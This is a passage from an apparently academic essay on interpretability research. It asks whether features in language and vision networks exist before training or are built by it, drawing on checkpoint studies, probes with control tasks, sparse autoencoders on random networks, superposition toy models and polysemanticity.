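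Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) report the sharpest jumps in *The Birth of Knowledge*. They gave exam questions to 25 checkpoints of a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model and counted how many of a set of labeled concepts became active. Fewer than 3% were active during the first 1,000 steps. The share rose by 19.4 percentage points at step 5,000 and by another 17.5 between steps 10,000 and 20,000. It then fell by 31.8 points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, rose by 55.9 between steps 30,000 and 40,000, and ended above 99%. Physics and mathematics concepts appeared early, while history and biology concepts stayed inactive until about step 10,000.

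These figures are weak evidence about when the concepts formed. Sawmya and colleagues trained their autoencoder only on the final checkpoint and applied it unchanged to the earlier ones. If features rotate during training, as Ge and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both found, the autoencoder can miss a concept that the model already represents in another direction. Sawmya and colleagues rotated the activations of models of different sizes into a common frame before comparing them, but did not do this for different checkpoints. Their autoencoder also allowed only one active entry per question, so a concept counted only when its entry was the strongest. The large dip and recovery may therefore reflect changes in the features' directions as much as the model losing and regaining knowledge.

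The other results are easier to reconcile. Many features start to form around the same time but take very different amounts of time to develop. Xu and colleagues average over 25 examples and plot the result against the logarithm of the training step, which both affect how steep a change looks. Checkpoint spacing matters too. Pythia's public checkpoints go from step 512 to step 1,000 and then come every 1,000 steps, so a feature that grew steadily over 400 steps could seem to appear all at once.

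Slow growth does not fit well with triggering, in which brief exposure is supposed to release something largely complete. A nativist could compare the shared onset to puberty, which arrives on a biological schedule, but the explanation from token frequencies is simpler because it links the onset to what the model still has to learn from its data.

### Whether a rotated feature is still the same feature

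A crosscoder treats a feature as the same at two checkpoints if it is active on the same inputs. Lindsey and colleagues contrast this with earlier work that required the same direction. Under that stricter standard, a feature whose direction turned by 90 degrees would count as new. A crosscoder would record it as one feature that rotated, even if training had discarded the original direction and built a separate one to represent the same content. So it is partly an assumption of the method that a rotated feature is still the same feature.

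Ge and colleagues argue that their crosscoder does not combine unrelated features in one entry, because such an entry would respond to a confusing mixture of inputs, and their entries are generally easy to interpret. This is a reasonable argument for features with different activation patterns, but it does not address two features that have the same pattern at different times in training.

The opposite error also occurs, when one feature is split across several dictionary entries. Ge and colleagues found three entries that all respond to long passages of repeated text, each present during a different period of training. As they enlarged the dictionary from 6,144 to 98,304 entries, more entries had similar directions, although almost exactly one was active at each checkpoint after step 2,000. A feature that seems to first appear at step 20,000 may therefore be an older feature now represented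 by a different entry. They report that this is rare and mostly affects features that are active very often.

A feature can have a positive norm at step 0 even if the untrained model does not represent it. The encoder computes a feature's strength from all the checkpoints, so the trained checkpoints can determine which tokens count as plural nouns. The untrained model has distinct activations for "dogs" and "keys", and the decoder may find a direction that partly correlates with the plural feature even though nothing in that model groups plurals together.

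Training might also rotate the whole activation space. Every feature would then point in a new direction, but the relations between features would stay the same, and their effects on the output could too if the later weights rotated to match. Comparing each feature only with its own earlier direction cannot rule this out. The growth in decoder norms is better evidence that something new has formed, because a rotation alone would not change the norms. This growth also agrees with the measure of Xu and colleagues, which does not depend on the orientation of the space and shows the examples of a concept gradually moving closer together.

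### Information that the model's output does not yet show

Many studies date an ability by when the model starts to give correct answers. But the answers pass through a final matrix, the readout, which is also still being learned. If h is the model's last hidden state, meaning its activations just before the output, and w_v is the row of the readout for token v, the score of that token is

score(v) = h · w_v

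A model can therefore fail either because h lacks the relevant information or because h encodes it along a direction that the readout does not yet use.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) separated the two possibilities. (This is a different group from the one that analyzed modular addition.) Given the text "The keys to the cabinet", a one-billion-parameter Pythia model at step 1,000 produces a hidden state that the readout from that step decodes as "is" and the final readout decodes as "are".

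They tested this more systematically on the 6.9-billion-parameter model, with 320 sentences of the same kind. At step 512, a probe identified the subject as singular or plural with 93% accuracy, up from 60% at step 0, so most of this information came from training. But the model chose the right verb only half the time, which is chance. By step 2,000, both scores were 100%. The probe could therefore decode subject number before the model used it to choose a verb. The lag may be short, since the model's choices had improved by step 1,000, the next checkpoint tested.

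He and colleagues then kept the hidden states fixed and scored them with readouts from other checkpoints. No readout from an intermediate checkpoint did better than chance on subject number with the hidden states from step 512. This suggests that a more developed readout would not have been enough and the hidden state also had to change.

Swapping in a later readout improved ordinary next-token prediction. In the one-billion-parameter model, applying the readout from step 1,000 to hidden states from step 256 lowered the loss by 1.50, making the correct token about 4.5 times as probable. For hidden states from step 512, it lowered the loss by 0.15. However, almost 98% of the test text was in languages other than English, and Pythia's training data are mostly English. On the English text, the best swaps lowered the loss by only about 0.05 and 0.06.

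Using the final readout at step 1,000 raised accuracy on the agreement sentences from 80% to 92.5%. But when He and colleagues first rotated the final readout as a whole to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible, accuracy dropped to 56.6%. The improvement therefore depends on the final readout's orientation, not only on how its rows relate to one another.

He and colleagues also fitted a crosscoder to the readout weights. In all three Pythia models, the readout reorganized most between about steps 512 and 1,600, close to the turning point that Ge and colleagues found in the middle layers. Around the same time, probes on the smallest model's readout rows began to decode categories of words, such as nouns for animals. Median accuracy over 35 categories rose from chance at initialization to 87% at the end of training, and every category was decodable by step 1,000.

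To test whether the speed of the readout affects these dates, He and colleagues trained small models with 31 million parameters from the same random weights and on the same data. Only the readout's learning rate differed:

| Readout learning rate | Median peak of readout features | Gap between probe and output closes by |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter of normal | Step 128 | Step 2,048 |
| Normal | Step 64 | Step 1,024 |
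| Four times normal | Step 32 | Step 1,024 |

The gap here concerns how common the next token is, a much simpler property than subject number. Before it closed, the gap was larger when the readout learned more slowly. Halving the learning-rate warmup period did not change when the readout features peaked.

At step 128, the fastest model's loss was 1.20 lower than the normal model's, but the final losses of all the models were within 0.06 of each other. An early advantage in behavior can therefore come from a faster readout rather than better learning overall. He and colleagues trained only one model per setting. The effect may also be smaller in larger models, because the readout held about 42% of the weights in their models, compared with about 10% in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model.

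When the task was to choose between "herself" and "himself", the probe and the model's own answers improved together, so the probe does not always improve first.

In other tasks, a high probe score reveals little about training. One task is to name who receives the ring in "Lisa and Jane went to the store. Jane waited. Lisa gave the ring to". Before any training, a probe could already tell with about 92% accuracy whether the answer was the first or the second name. In another task, choosing the greater of two numbers, the probe reached 86% before training and 100% after it, although the 6.9-billion-parameter model answered 63% correctly at the end. He et al. point out that the probe could have learned a value for each number from its token, so even a perfect score does not show that the model compares the two numbers.

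## What can be decoded from networks that were never trained

Probes often do well on untrained networks because random weights mix the inputs without losing the information in them. Suppose a layer turns two inputs, x₁ and x₂, into h₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂. Neither unit corresponds to x₁, but (h₁ + 2h₂)/3 equals x₁ exactly, and a probe can learn those weights from examples. It could learn to recover x₂ or 5x₁ − 3x₂ just as easily. More generally, if a layer computes h = Wx and has at least as many units as inputs, a random W almost always allows an exact reconstruction of x, so a linear probe can read from h any property it can read from x. Nonlinear units make some further properties readable, as in random-feature models.

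It is therefore easy to decode information from a network at initialization. But researchers have also reported things in untrained networks that look more like concepts or skills, including interpretable features, units tuned to numbers and faces, and circuits for arithmetic.

### Checking probes with random labels

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to tell how much of a probe's accuracy is due to the probe itself learning the task. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, every word gets a random label that it keeps wherever it appears, so "dog" might always be labeled a preposition. A probe can only succeed at this by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its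 accuracy on the control task.

These are the results for a linear probe:

| Source of the activations | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

A part-of-speech probe is almost as accurate on an untrained version of ELMo's second layer as on the trained one. Word identity is harder to read from the trained layer, so the probe must be relying more on something else to reach the same accuracy. In the untrained layers, knowing the word is usually enough to guess its part of speech. Those layers also received ELMo's trained word vectors as input, so this baseline was partly trained.

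The difference between untrained and trained layers is harder to see with more powerful probes. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97% on both the untrained layers and ELMo's second layer, with a selectivity of only 1.6 on the untrained layers and 8.8 on ELMo's. The accuracy gap was wider when the task was to identify which other word each word depends on grammatically, which relies more on context. A simple probe scored 79.9% on that task with the untrained layers and 89.7% with ELMo's first layer.

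*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the selectivity measure's assumption that a representation contains no information about random labels. Its prompt-based probe was the least selective of those compared, but its other tests suggested the opposite. The objection is fair, because a representation that makes words easy to identify also makes their random labels easy to learn. For untrained networks, however, we want to know how easily a probe can identify the word.

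Control tasks are still in use, and Barez and colleagues present them as a baseline for probe accuracy. The control has to match the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning, where the likely shortcut is a state's position in the chain, so its controls assign or shuffle labels by position.

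### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders need no labels, so one might expect them to find meaningful features only in trained networks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They fitted autoencoders to five versions of each model:

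- the trained model
- the model at step 0
- a re-randomized model, with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- a re-randomized model that kept the trained embeddings and output matrix
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a token never had the same vector twice

They then scored 100 entries from each autoencoder automatically. A large language model read the passages that most activated an entry and wrote an explanation of what the entry responds to. It was then given passages with some tokens highlighted and used the explanation to judge whether those were the tokens that activated the entry. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

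In the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions did somewhat worse. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of trained and random models about equally well. Training the autoencoders on ten times as much data did not change the pattern in the two models tested.

Individual entries show how a random network can score so well. At step 0, one entry in the largest model responded to the word "trainers", whether it meant people, medical simulators or shoes. In the re-randomized version, another responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model described this entry as nouns for individuals or entities that possess or have authority over something. Ge and colleagues had also found mostly token features at step 0 with their crosscoder,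 and these features later weakened.

Heap and colleagues used a simple measure to separate such entries from more abstract ones. If p_i is the share of an entry's total activation that falls on token i, the entropy is

H = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i

An entry that responds only to "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four tokens has an entropy of 2. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models. It was generally lower in the random models and did not rise with depth, so most of their entries remained tied to one or a few tokens.

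The noise control had the highest entropy, so high entropy alone does not make an entry abstract. The trained model differed in having a group of entries that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their explanations. In the random models, entries that responded to more tokens tended to have worse explanations.

Heap and colleagues offer two possible reasons why random networks yield interpretable entries. The first is that text is already sparse, since any point in it mentions only a few of the many things it could, and random layers preserve this sparsity. If an input is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero, then a layer that multiplies it by W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but leaves z the same.

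The second is that random layers create sparse structure themselves. When Heap and colleagues passed pure noise through a small untrained network, an autoencoder could represent the output almost as sparsely as when the input was sparse. Word vectors also became easier to represent sparsely after passing through such a network.

They leave open which effect matters more. But sparsity is different from interpretability, and the noise control suggests that interpretability depends on the input. When tokens did not have consistent vectors, even the trained weights gave entries that the language model could not explain.

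Two earlier comparisons did separate trained from random models. Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that automatic scores clearly distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones, which is consistent with the larger gap that Heap and colleagues found in small models. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because useful chess concepts are not necessarily rare. A word like "serendipitous" is rare and has its own meaning, so an entry that tracks it looks like a concept. A knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, may be common, and no single input symbol corresponds to it.

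Tests that use labels also distinguish trained from random models. *SAEBench* (2025) compared autoencoders fitted to a trained one-billion-parameter Pythia model with autoencoders fitted to a random one. The trained model's autoencoders did significantly better on most measures that check for specific, labeled concepts. Ordinary probes reached 94% on the trained model's activations and 84% on the random model's.

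### Units for numbers and faces

Claims about untrained vision networks are stronger, because they concern single units that were never fitted to the data. Many of the experiments use AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012 whose first five layers apply small filters across the whole image. In 2019, Nasr and colleagues studied a similar network that had been trained only to classify objects. They reported that nearly 10% of the units in its last filter layer responded selectively to the number of dots in a picture.

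In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (2020), Jang, Kim and colleagues found such units in an AlexNet whose trained weights they had shuffled. The full study by Kim and colleagues used random initial weights. According to KAIST Breakthroughs' *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (2021), the units could be used to compare numbers of dots even when the set with fewer dots had the larger total area or dot size. Kim and colleagues traced the tuning to units in earlier layers whose activity steadily rises or falls as dots are added. A later unit that by chance combines input from both kinds can respond most to a number in between.

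*On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) showed that the statistical test behind the original finding has a serious weakness when few pictures are used. A unit passes if its response differs significantly between numbers but not between three sets of pictures, which control for features such as dot size and total area. With seven pictures for each combination of number and set, 12.8% of the units in a random network passed. In the object-trained network, the share fell to about 2% with 20 pictures per combination and to zero with 80, and the random network's share also became very small. In a network trained to recognize numbers, about 60% of units still passed with 100 pictures per combination.

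This is likely because a small sample of pictures can easily show no significant difference between the picture sets. With more pictures, the influence of size and area becomes detectable and the unit fails the test. Most of these units therefore probably respond to a mix of number and other properties.

*Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that the properties are mixed. The team, which includes one of the original authors, replicated the basic result with AlexNet. By the usual test, 7.7% of units were number-selective in the untrained network and 5.7% after training on photographs. A linear classifier trained on the activations correctly identified which of two pictures had more dots 84.5% of the time in the untrained network and 85.4% in the trained one.

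They then gave the classifier a harder task, choosing which of two pictures had the larger proportion of white dots when that picture had fewer white dots. For example, three white dots out of four is a larger proportion than five out of ten. The classifier was at chance (49.9%) on the untrained network and scored 60.6% on the trained one. In all 12 network designs that Cho and colleagues examined, training on photographs moved number and proportion onto more clearly separate directions. Training without category labels, or on structured artificial images, also separated them. The untrained network therefore contains information about number, but training does much to separate it from information about other quantities.

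*Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021) reports similar findings for faces. About 250 of the 43,264 units in the last filter layer of a random AlexNet responded significantly more to faces than to hands, horns, flowers, chairs or scrambled faces. They also responded more strongly to new faces than to other objects, and a classifier trained on their activity could detect faces. Changing the scale of the random weights made little difference.

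The random networks had units selective not only for faces but also for 39 of 1,000 categories of photographs, including the gazania, a daisy-like flower. Categories whose images formed a tighter cluster in the network's activations tended to have a larger number of selective units. Baek and colleagues conclude that such units arise for objects with a simple, distinctive shape.

Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, looked for units selective for faces, bodies and scenes in 36 trained networks and 20 random ones. They required a large statistical difference and then checked the units on a separate set of images. The trained networks had such units, but none of the random ones met the criterion for all three categories. With a looser threshold, they found some units in random networks, but the units' preferences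 did not consistently carry over to the new images. The choice of comparison images may partly explain why this conflicts with Baek and colleagues' result for new faces. For now, face selectivity in random networks looks like a weak tendency that depends on how researchers measure it.

### Random transformers with trained embeddings

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, tested whether an untrained transformer can already carry out whole computations. They froze the attention and hidden layers at their random initial values and trained only the input embeddings and the output matrix. Training could therefore change how inputs were encoded and how results were read out, but not the processing in between.

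They tested two-layer models on four tasks. The recall task lists labels with values, then repeats one label and asks for its value, much as an induction head would supply it. Width is the number of activations at each position:

| Task | Embeddings and output only, width 1,024 | Embeddings and output only, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
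| Recall | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Balanced parentheses | 100% | 87.3% | 100% |

The wide random networks used familiar mechanisms. Their embeddings placed the numbers around circles for modular addition, and their attention on the recall task resembled that of induction heads. The architecture contributes too, since a fully trained LSTM, an older type of network, got only 53% of the ten-digit sums right.

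Zhong and Andreas explain the results by subspace selection. A wide random network computes different things in different small subspaces of its activations, and the trained embeddings steer the input into a subspace where the computation is useful. On this view, the algorithm was already present in the random network, and training only had to find the right encoding.

But much of the performance depends on the encoding. When they trained only the output matrix, which amounts to fitting a linear probe to the untrained network, the model got 47.9% of its training sums right and 0.4% of new ones, below the 0.5% expected from guessing. A linear probe therefore could not decode a general rule for sums until training had arranged the number embeddings in circles. Earlier experiments had frozen random embeddings and trained the later layers instead, which also worked. For modular addition, it seems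 that either the embeddings or the later layers can stay random if the others can adapt to them.

The approach also has limits. In a test of memorizing arbitrary associations, a fully trained model learned 81% of them and a random one 5%. On simple children's stories, a random transformer of width 512 wrote mostly grammatical but rather incoherent text, and its loss was about the same as that of a fully trained model of width 32. Random transformers also failed to imitate other small networks that were more than a dozen or so units wide. Random transformers seem to provide only computations that fit into a few dimensions, leaving training to build the rest.

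These results strengthen the case for expressibility by showing that a useful circuit can be expressible even when most of the network is random and frozen. This does not mean the circuit is decodable or used before training.

### Whether the untrained features are innate

None of these untrained networks used its apparent features to do anything. The random Pythia models predicted text very badly, and researchers trained separate classifiers on the networks' activations to compare numbers or detect faces. Zhong and Andreas's frozen layers do contribute to correct answers, but only after embeddings have been trained for them.

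"Innate" is a poor description of the token features. The random weights give each token a vector, but the designers chose the list of tokens, and the autoencoder learned from text which tokens to track. With different text, the same weights would yield different features. A nativist could count the token vectors as an innate stock of primitives. This would be a modest nativism, comparable to the built-in sensory ideas that Locke and Hume accepted, and much weaker than the claim that the concept CARBURETOR is innate.

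The face units are a better candidate, because a random unit's preference exists before the network has processed any image. But nothing in the random weights marks faces as a category. The similarities among faces come from the photographs, which people sorted into groups. The random weights also contain no list of concepts for experience to trigger.

Training could still build on these weak preferences, and a nativist could then argue that they are something like an innate disposition that experience maintains. Baek and colleagues found some support for this when training on photographs with added faces sharpened face-selectivity and training on photographs without recognizable faces weakened it. They suggest that training strengthens the best face units and prunes the weaker ones.

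The evidence against this is more direct for number. *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations* (Mistry, Strock and colleagues, 2023) followed individual units in a network that had learned to recognize objects and then learned to name the number of dots in a picture. Before the number training, the network's last layer already contained number-selective units, but its answers were little better than chance. Afterward, only 2.9% of those units still preferred the same number, 17% preferred a different one, and 80% were no longer selective. Removing the units that had kept their preference did not reduce accuracy. This network did not start from random weights, so the result is only indirect evidence about initialization, but it shows that a unit can be selective for a number before number training and still not be needed for what the network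 learns.

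## Superposition and whether the feature space exists before training

No part of the untrained networks depended on the features that researchers found there. A nativist can still make the more abstract claim that the direction a feature ends up in was already part of the activation space before training. Superposition makes this claim more tempting because it allows an enormous number of usable directions.

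Superposition works because features add. In *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues showed this with pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and the two together. Adding an image model's activations for the elephant to those for the ball gave a result close to its activations for the picture of both. Paul Smolensky, who later objected to Fodor's argument at the 2005 symposium, defined this property in 1990: the representation of a conjunction is the sum of the representations of its parts.

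### Five features in two dimensions

If every feature needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, a layer with m units could hold only m features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks that hold more. The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. A feature is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers and then tries to restore it:

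h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Column W_i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i, and the network restores the feature by measuring how far h extends along that same direction. Training minimizes

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i · (x_i − x′_i)²

where the importance I_i sets how much an error on feature i counts.

With five features of different importance and two dimensions, the result depends on sparsity:

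| Sparsity | What the trained network stores |
|---|---|
| 0% | The two most important features, at right angles |
| 80% | The four most important features, as two pairs of opposite directions |
| 90% | All five features, arranged as a pentagon |

Neighboring directions in the pentagon are 72° apart (cosine 0.31), and non-neighboring directions are 144° apart (cosine −0.81). If the features are numbered in order around the pentagon, each direction has length 1, and there is no bias, then activating only feature 1, with value 1, gives outputs of 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31 before the ReLU. The ReLU removes the negative errors. Trained networks also learn slightly negative biases, which reduce the positive errors, and slightly longer directions, which make up for the effect of the biases on the correct output.

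The scheme fails when several features are active at once. If features 1 and 3 both have the value 1, the outputs are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0 and 0, so the strongest output is for feature 2, which is inactive. Two or more of the five features are active in only about 8% of inputs at 90% sparsity, but in 26% at 80% sparsity.

A smaller example in Shi, Li and colleagues' survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) shows the trade-off exactly. A network has one dimension for two features, each present with probability p. If it stores only one of them, its expected squared error is p. If it stores them as +1 and −1, they cancel when both are present and the network recovers neither, so the expected error is 2p². For p = 0.1, the errors are 0.1 and 0.02, and sharing is better whenever p is below one half. This result depends on the ReLU, because without it the best readout explains only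 half the variance of each feature.

A feature's importance also affects whether and how a network represents it. When Elhage and colleagues varied the importance of the second of two features, the network either left that feature out, stored it in superposition or gave it the whole dimension, with sharp transitions between these outcomes.

They also trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

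D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature in an opposite pair has a value of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and one in a pentagon has a value of 2/5. The measured values clustered at these fractions and at the values for triangles (2/3) and tetrahedra (3/4). Elhage and colleagues suspect that this neat geometry is partly specific to their model.

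The toy model cannot show how a network learns to detect a property, because the designers supply every feature as a separate input. Training only determines which features get directions and what those directions are.

### How many directions there are

A space with d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. For two random directions, the probability that their cosine is larger than ε, in either sign, is at most about 2·exp(−dε²/2). Among N random directions there are about N²/2 pairs, so one expects at most N²·exp(−dε²/2) pairs to overlap by more than ε. That number stays below one up to about

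N = exp(dε²/4)

For d = 4,096, a common width for medium-sized language models, this gives:

| Largest cosine allowed (ε) | Smallest angle | Number of directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.3° | 28,000 |
| 0.12 | 83.1° | 2.5 million |
| 0.2 | 78.5° | 6 × 10¹⁷ |

The calculation uses random directions and no information about the data. A nativist can therefore argue that the space contained a suitable direction for every feature before training, and that training only put these directions to use. We can call this the argument from implicit availability.

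The count only limits the overlap between pairs of directions, but overlaps add up when many features are active. With ε = 0.2, five active features could in the worst case make an absent sixth look fully present. Shi and colleagues report that if one fixed linear readout has to work for every combination of active features, the width must grow almost quadratically with the number of features active at once. The space can still hold a vast number of features if few of them are active at once.

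### What turns a direction into a feature

For a network to have a feature and use it, three things must hold:

- the direction exists
- inputs with the property push the activations along it
- later layers read it.

Only the existence of the direction comes free for every property.

The existence of these directions is an even weaker condition than expressibility. A network that sees only the latest character cannot represent whether that character is inside a quotation, whatever its weights. With 4,096 units, it would still have all the directions in the table, so their existence cannot make the feature possible.

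Nothing about a direction connects it with a particular property. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can rotate all the columns of W together in the toy model without changing any output. Before training, the space has room for the features a network will later learn, but a direction that represents plural nouns in one network could represent anything in another.

Before training, inputs push activations along a suitable direction for some properties but not others. Random weights already give each token its own direction, which is why sparse autoencoders find token features in random transformers. Random weights also make some simple combinations available. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Hänni and colleagues that suitable random one-layer networks make "both A and B are present" readable for every pair of inputs. The readout combines the units according to the signs of their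 random weights, and its error shrinks as the layer gets wider. However, the representations of these combinations are complex, and the network itself does not use them.

A property such as being a plural noun is different because it depends on facts about English that random weights do not contain. In the Pythia models, training did not simply strengthen early directions for such properties. A model could also encode whether a subject was singular or plural before it began using this information to predict the verb's form.

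A layer can also store far more features than it can compute. Shi and colleagues explain a result by Adler and Shavit about networks that must be able to compute any chosen list of n such "both present" features. Storing n features takes a width that grows only with log n. Computing them in a fixed number of layers takes a width of at least about √(n · log n), because the weights have to specify which pairs to combine. Ignoring constant factors, a width of 4,096 would be enough for about two million computed features, compared with 6 × 10¹⁷ available directions. The bound applies to networks that can handle every possible list, and particular lists may need less width. Still, it shows that even if features are implicitly available as directions, the weights have to specify which properties to represent.

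In one toy model, the feature directions exist before training, as the nativist assumes. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,024 features random directions in a smaller space, with 512 dimensions in one case, and kept those directions fixed. Training changed only the output biases and a matrix that processes the compressed activations.

With compression, the network learned all the features in parallel, and for much of training its loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. Without compression, it learned them one after another, starting with the most frequent. Random directions can therefore work well for representing features. But the designers had connected each feature to its direction, whereas an ordinary language model has to learn most of those connections.

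Random directions can also mislead researchers. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which sparse autoencoders whose directions stayed close to their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

Features in superposition can be primitive. A defender of Fodor might also argue that they cannot, because when there are more features than dimensions, some directions can be written as sums of others. In the pentagon, for example, W₂ = 1.62 × (W₁ + W₃). But this equation relates the vehicles, not their content. Feature 2 is not a compound, because it occurs in the data independently of features 1 and 3 and the network does not compute it from them. The overlap only means that the network responds to features 1 and 3 together as if feature 2 were present, as in the earlier example.

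### How training uses the space

Even when directions are available, training may leave features without one. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, used the toy model with 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow networks, some features ended up with directions of normal length and others with almost none. All of them were represented only above a critical width, which grows roughly as

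m* ~ E · log(n/E)

Here n is the number of features and E is the average number that are active. For these values the expression is about 265, up to a constant factor.

Below that width, the extra interference from representing the remaining features would have outweighed the benefit. Since the features were statistically identical, only chance could determine which ones the network left out. When Guo and colleagues made some features more frequent than others, the frequent ones were more likely to get a direction.

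The data also influence the angles between directions. Elhage and colleagues found that features that never occur together tend to take opposite directions. Features that always occur together tend to be perpendicular, or side by side if there isn't room.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) tested a similar network on real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage from Wikipedia, and the network had to compress this record into far fewer dimensions. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. "Christmas" lay near "December", so the presence of one word helped the network restore the other. Under strong compression, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters weakened as the number of dimensions grew, but weight decay brought them back.

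Prieto and colleagues explain that overlap is useful when features are correlated, because some of the interference then points to words that are present. Overlap of this kind also needs smaller weights, so weight decay favors it. The circle of months appeared even when they applied principal component analysis directly to the word counts, so it comes from the text and not from the network's random initial weights.

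The argument from implicit availability does not explain such a circle. Random directions have no calendar order, so "December" is as likely to lie near "July" as near "Christmas". The space contained a suitable circle before training, but it also contained every other arrangement, as with the circles in modular addition.

Klindt and colleagues describe a theorem showing that, under certain assumptions, a network trained to classify its inputs recovers the hidden variables that generated them, up to a linear transformation. The data therefore determine which variables the network represents but not the directions it uses to represent them. One assumption is that the activations lose no information about these variables, which is a strong condition for a layer with fewer dimensions than features.

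Studies of when superposition forms have found sudden changes during training. Elhage and colleagues saw the loss drop suddenly as features jumped from one fraction of a dimension to another. *Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) reports a sharp reorganization around step 250 of 20,000 in a toy model with six features and two dimensions. The local learning coefficient, which Hoogland and colleagues used to find stages in a language model's training, fell by a factor of 3.3.

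*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) concludes that superposition in networks learning two or three tasks at once "does not arise at initialization" and builds up as training expands into more directions. This conclusion is based on the path of the weights during training, so it is only indirect evidence about features.

The amount of superposition in a layer also depends on the task. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) measured it in networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors. This training increased the number of features the networks represented when the task was simple for their size, and reduced it when the task was demanding.

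### Features that share a neuron by chance

Random initialization can affect how a network stores features. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. Superposition is the usual explanation, but Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024) that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for every feature to have its own.

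An earlier report by the team, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the mechanism in a version of the toy model with no biases and only one active feature per input. Training also penalizes the total size of the activations. While interference is negligible, a positive weight w from feature i to some neuron changes at about the rate

dw/dt = (1 − ‖W_i‖²) · w − λ

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that ‖W_i‖² is 0.9 and λ is 0.01. A weight of 0.3 then grows at a rate of 0.02, but a weight of 0.05 shrinks at a rate of 0.005. The same happens to negative weights, so each feature usually ends up on the neuron where its weight was largest at the start.

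Two features, say dogs and airplanes, may by chance have their largest weights on the same neuron. If the weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and at least one of them loses that neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU at the output removes the interference, so both can keep the neuron. With n features and m neurons, the probability that a given pair shares a neuron with opposite signs is 1/(2m), which gives about n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons. For 256 features, that is 64 out of 256 neurons, or 4 out of 4,096. The experiments agreed well with the formula. By the same formula, 256 features would need more than 16,000 neurons to bring the expected number below one.

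The result probably depends on how often features occur together in the data. A commenter on the report noted that sharing is harmless in this model because two features never occur in the same input, and that frequent co-occurrence might eliminate it. The team replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but they had not tested how much co-occurrence it would take to eliminate the effect.

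Other work also finds that initialization matters to varying degrees. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) compared networks trained with an activation penalty to a network trained without one but initialized with negative biases. The unpenalized network's neurons were about as specialized as those in the best penalized network, and its loss was lower. *Emergence of Frontier Superposition* (2026) derives a range of conditions under which initialization helps determine whether superposition forms. In contrast, *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) proves that in a simplified two-layer network, a neuron becomes specialized from almost any random initialization. The proof ignores interactions between neurons on the grounds that the initial weights are small.

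In the model of Lecomte and colleagues, training does not start from a blank slate, because the initial weights have a lasting effect on which neurons represent which features. But they don't determine which features the network learns. It learns to represent both dogs and airplanes whether or not the two share a neuron. With a different random seed, the dog feature might share a neuron with some other feature or have one to itself.

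## Lottery tickets and the view that training selects rather than builds

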